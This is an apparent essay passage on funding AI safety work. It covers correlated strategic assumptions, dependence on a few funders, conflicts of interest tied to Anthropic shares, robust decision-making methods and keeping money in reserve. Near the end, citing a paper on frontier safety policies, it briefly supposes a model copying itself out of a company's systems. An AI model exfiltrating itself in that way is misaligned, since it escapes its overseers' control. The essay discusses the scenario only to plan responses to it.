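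Competition threatens two of these assumptions, that companies will keep voluntary commitments and that governments will regulate AI. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause, and the Trump administration cites competition with China when it argues against regulation. Some funders support both approaches in case one fails, but this protects them much less than it seems to if a closer race would destroy both. Work that makes it easier for rivals to check on each other, such as ways of verifying what a data centre is doing, would help reduce the competitive pressure.

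Defences help least if somebody builds a misaligned superintelligence, which is the danger many of these funders worry about most. They look like the safest thing to fund because they appear in the last column of every row.

### Money from few sources

Strategies that share no assumptions will still fail together if one funder pays for all of them and runs out of money. Something like this happened in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed with its parent company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that non-profits had planned around grants the fund had promised, and that some grants already paid were clawed back. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

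AI safety still relies heavily on one foundation. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, though it gave no percentage. It also wrote that it could typically recommend to other donors projects that were two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety. Coefficient Giving had an interest in attracting those donors, but if even the lower figure is right, some very good projects are short of money because one foundation can't or won't pay for them.

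Adding donors gives less protection when the same event or mistake could affect them all. Suppose a research group has one funder, with a 10 per cent chance of pulling out in any year. If it had four equal funders instead, each with the same independent chance of leaving, the chance of losing more than half its budget in a year would fall from 10 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. If all four had made their money from the same company and would leave only if it collapsed, the chance would go back to 10 per cent. Relying on the same adviser can have a similar effect. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 donors who give to AI safety. Having that many donors makes the field much safer against the loss of one fortune, but hardly safer against errors in Coefficient Giving's judgement.

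The new money comes mainly from shares in AI companies, whose prices vary widely. Transformer put the Anthropic founders' pledges at $37.8 billion at the company's February valuation. At the offer price in November, they were worth $112 billion. Their value could presumably fall by two-thirds just as quickly. Transformer gives reasons to think this money is safer than FTX's was. Anthropic has a real product and revenue, and Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares. That protects grants that have already arrived, but a group that hires ten people because of a pledge could still find that the money never comes.

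TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing grew. Whether the case would grow depends on why prices fell. If AI progress had stalled, dangerous systems would be further away and a smaller budget would matter less. TNW would be right if prices fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, or because a price war had led companies to cut corners.

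The connection also has an advantage that TNW doesn't mention, because donors who hold AI shares will probably be richest if AI advances fastest, which is when safety work needs the most money. A funder that cares only about AI risk therefore has some reason to keep its shares. Its grantees have to pay salaries even during a crash, so they should want less exposure to share prices, for example through several years' funding up front. Neither policy makes up for lost time, since people who need five years of training can't complete it if the money arrives a year before transformative AI.

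For now most of this AI money is still to come, although Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

### "Not the Anthropic Foundation"

Donors who own part of an AI company may also be reluctant to pay for work that would hurt it. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A commenter on an effective altruism forum predicted, more mildly, that donors from inside the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

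Open Philanthropy is tied to Anthropic through Moskovitz's investment and through its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. According to KSL, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. This addresses personal gain, but the non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and outsiders can't check whom it supports without knowing which one it is.

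When Smith put the accusation to Alexander Berger, he replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Berger didn't think Coefficient Giving had the same personal stakes as "the other players", and said it also worked on many of the same issues as the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired one of his colleagues. Smith had asked in the context of the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, so Berger was mostly denying that he takes sides between the two companies. Elmore wants both of them to stop, so she is unlikely to be reassured that Coefficient Giving gets on well with each.

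Elmore's evidence is thin, however. Coefficient Giving refuses most of the projects it considers, and it believes that democracies should keep their lead in AI, which would count against some campaigns for a pause regardless of Anthropic's share price. Some of its grantees also criticise AI companies publicly. A fairer test would be whether Coefficient Giving funds work that fits its stated strategy but would cost Anthropic money, such as an audit that might delay the release of a Claude model. If it regularly turned such projects down while funding similar work on other developers, Elmore would have a strong case.

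Donations from Anthropic employees can favour one side without anyone being corrupt. People who work there generally think the world is better off with a careful company among the leading developers, or they would work elsewhere. They will naturally give to groups that agree with them, and give very little to a campaign to shut down their employer. Funders without AI shares, or without friends at the companies, could do a lot of good by supporting work these donors are likely to leave out.

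Outside reviewers of AI companies can have financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic's safety policy requires that independent reviewers have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A non-profit that got half its budget from those employees would have a great deal to lose, even though it owned no shares. It could reduce the danger by limiting how much it accepts from any one company's staff and publishing the figure. Transformer, which has published some of the best reporting on this conflict, has a similar one and discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving.

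### Choosing without probabilities

Some planners think the problem starts with assigning probabilities at all. Under deep uncertainty, people can list several plausible outcomes but can't say which are more likely, or they know only that they don't know. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) takes this definition from operations research and examines robust decision-making, a method that Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed for such cases. According to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, the aim is to make better decisions without waiting for better predictions.

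The analyst begins with a few candidate strategies and a computer model of the problem. The computer runs each strategy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and software then searches for what the failures have in common. A strategy might fail, for example, whenever growth is slow and fuel is cheap. The planners can then change the strategy to cope with those futures, and look for others in which the new version would fail.

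In an early example described by Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and the two together. They tested the policies under 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions. For each combination, they calculated a policy's regret, the difference between its result and that of the best policy under those assumptions. They found that adding subsidies could improve on the tax alone if buyers had different preferences and the new technology either got cheaper at scale or people learned from using it. Someone who disliked subsidies could accept this finding without agreeing on how likely those conditions were.

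AI strategists don't have a model like that. Climate economists can reject assumptions that contradict decades of data on growth and energy, but nobody has data on how hard it is to align a superintelligence. A funder can still do a small version of the test by hand. The table shows the chance of catastrophe remaining after a large grant to one of three strategies, again with invented numbers.

| Grant | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is nearly impossible |
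|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Testing | 3% | 15% | 77% |
| Alignment research | 3% | 10% | 79% |
| Campaign for a halt | 6% | 17% | 60% |

Suppose the funder considers a strategy acceptable only if it removes at least two percentage points of risk in every scenario. Only testing qualifies. Research removes just one point if alignment is nearly impossible, and the campaign makes things slightly worse if alignment is easy. But testing still does very little in the worst scenario, where it leaves a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 60 per cent under the campaign.

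Other rules that avoid probabilities would choose the campaign. One is to pick the strategy with the best worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), on the economics of climate change, describes this rule's results as "often too conservative". In the table, for example, only the last column affects the choice, so the funder would pick the campaign even if alignment were almost certainly easy. Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, which is the most a strategy could fall short of the best choice. That is 17 points for testing, 19 for research and 7 for the campaign.

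If the funder is willing to use probabilities, its choice depends mainly on how likely it thinks the scenario in the last column is. If it considers the first two scenarios equally likely, research removes the most risk on average when the chance that alignment is nearly impossible is below about 21 per cent. Above that, the campaign removes the most, and testing never does. Even Convergence Analysis, which favours scenario planning, accepts that most strategies will work in only some scenarios, so somebody still has to decide which scenarios are likelier.

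Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that robust methods may rely on probabilities anyway. To say that a strategy does well in "most" futures, an analyst has to count futures, and counting them treats each as equally important. If the analyst had generated twice as many futures with slow growth, a different strategy might have come out as robust. They think this objection may have an answer. They also ask why a funder should settle for a strategy that is good enough when it could look for the best one that is also robust. They tentatively defend settling for good enough by comparing it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Each future is like a voter, and the strategy with the most approvals wins. In the table above, though, the scenario with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe gets the same vote as the one with 5 per cent, which seems wrong.

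The method is more useful for finding weak points than for making the final choice. A funder that used it might still pay mainly for research, but would know that it had almost nothing in place for the case where alignment turns out to be nearly impossible.

### Keeping something in reserve

Robust plans usually include instructions for changing them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as it can, rather than try to win or slow a race. This is attractive if the country will learn which option it needs while it can still use it. That might not be true of a halt, which gets harder to enforce over time.

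AI developers' safety policies include little of this planning. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that they concentrate on preventing accidents and have little about how companies and governments would respond together after one. For example, the policies would not settle what everyone should do next if a model copied itself out of a company's systems but couldn't improve itself further.

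Mengesha proposes a public registry of such scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut something down. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when they had said they would. Mengesha credits developers with firm commitments to halt if they lack the required safeguards, but Anthropic had dropped its own pledge only weeks before the paper appeared, which supports the case for a bond.

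Companies have reasons to resist, since each would pay for its own preparations while everybody shared the benefit, and a public trigger would limit its freedom just when a rival was catching up. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power, and keeping the most sensitive plans confidential. A funder could pay for a small voluntary version without waiting for a law, perhaps starting with the companies and investigators who dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

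A funder can also hold some of its money in reserve. Suppose the funder with 100 units spends 25 on research and 25 on a slowdown, and keeps the other 50 until it learns which strategy is right. If it finds out in time, the right strategy gets 75 units and yields 8.7, compared with 7.1 if the funder had split all its money evenly at the start. If it finds out too late, the reserve is worthless and the yield is 5.0. Holding back half the money is worthwhile only if the chance of finding out in time is above about 57 per cent. A funder that expects the answer in 2029, but thinks transformative AI will probably arrive in 2028, should spend the money now.
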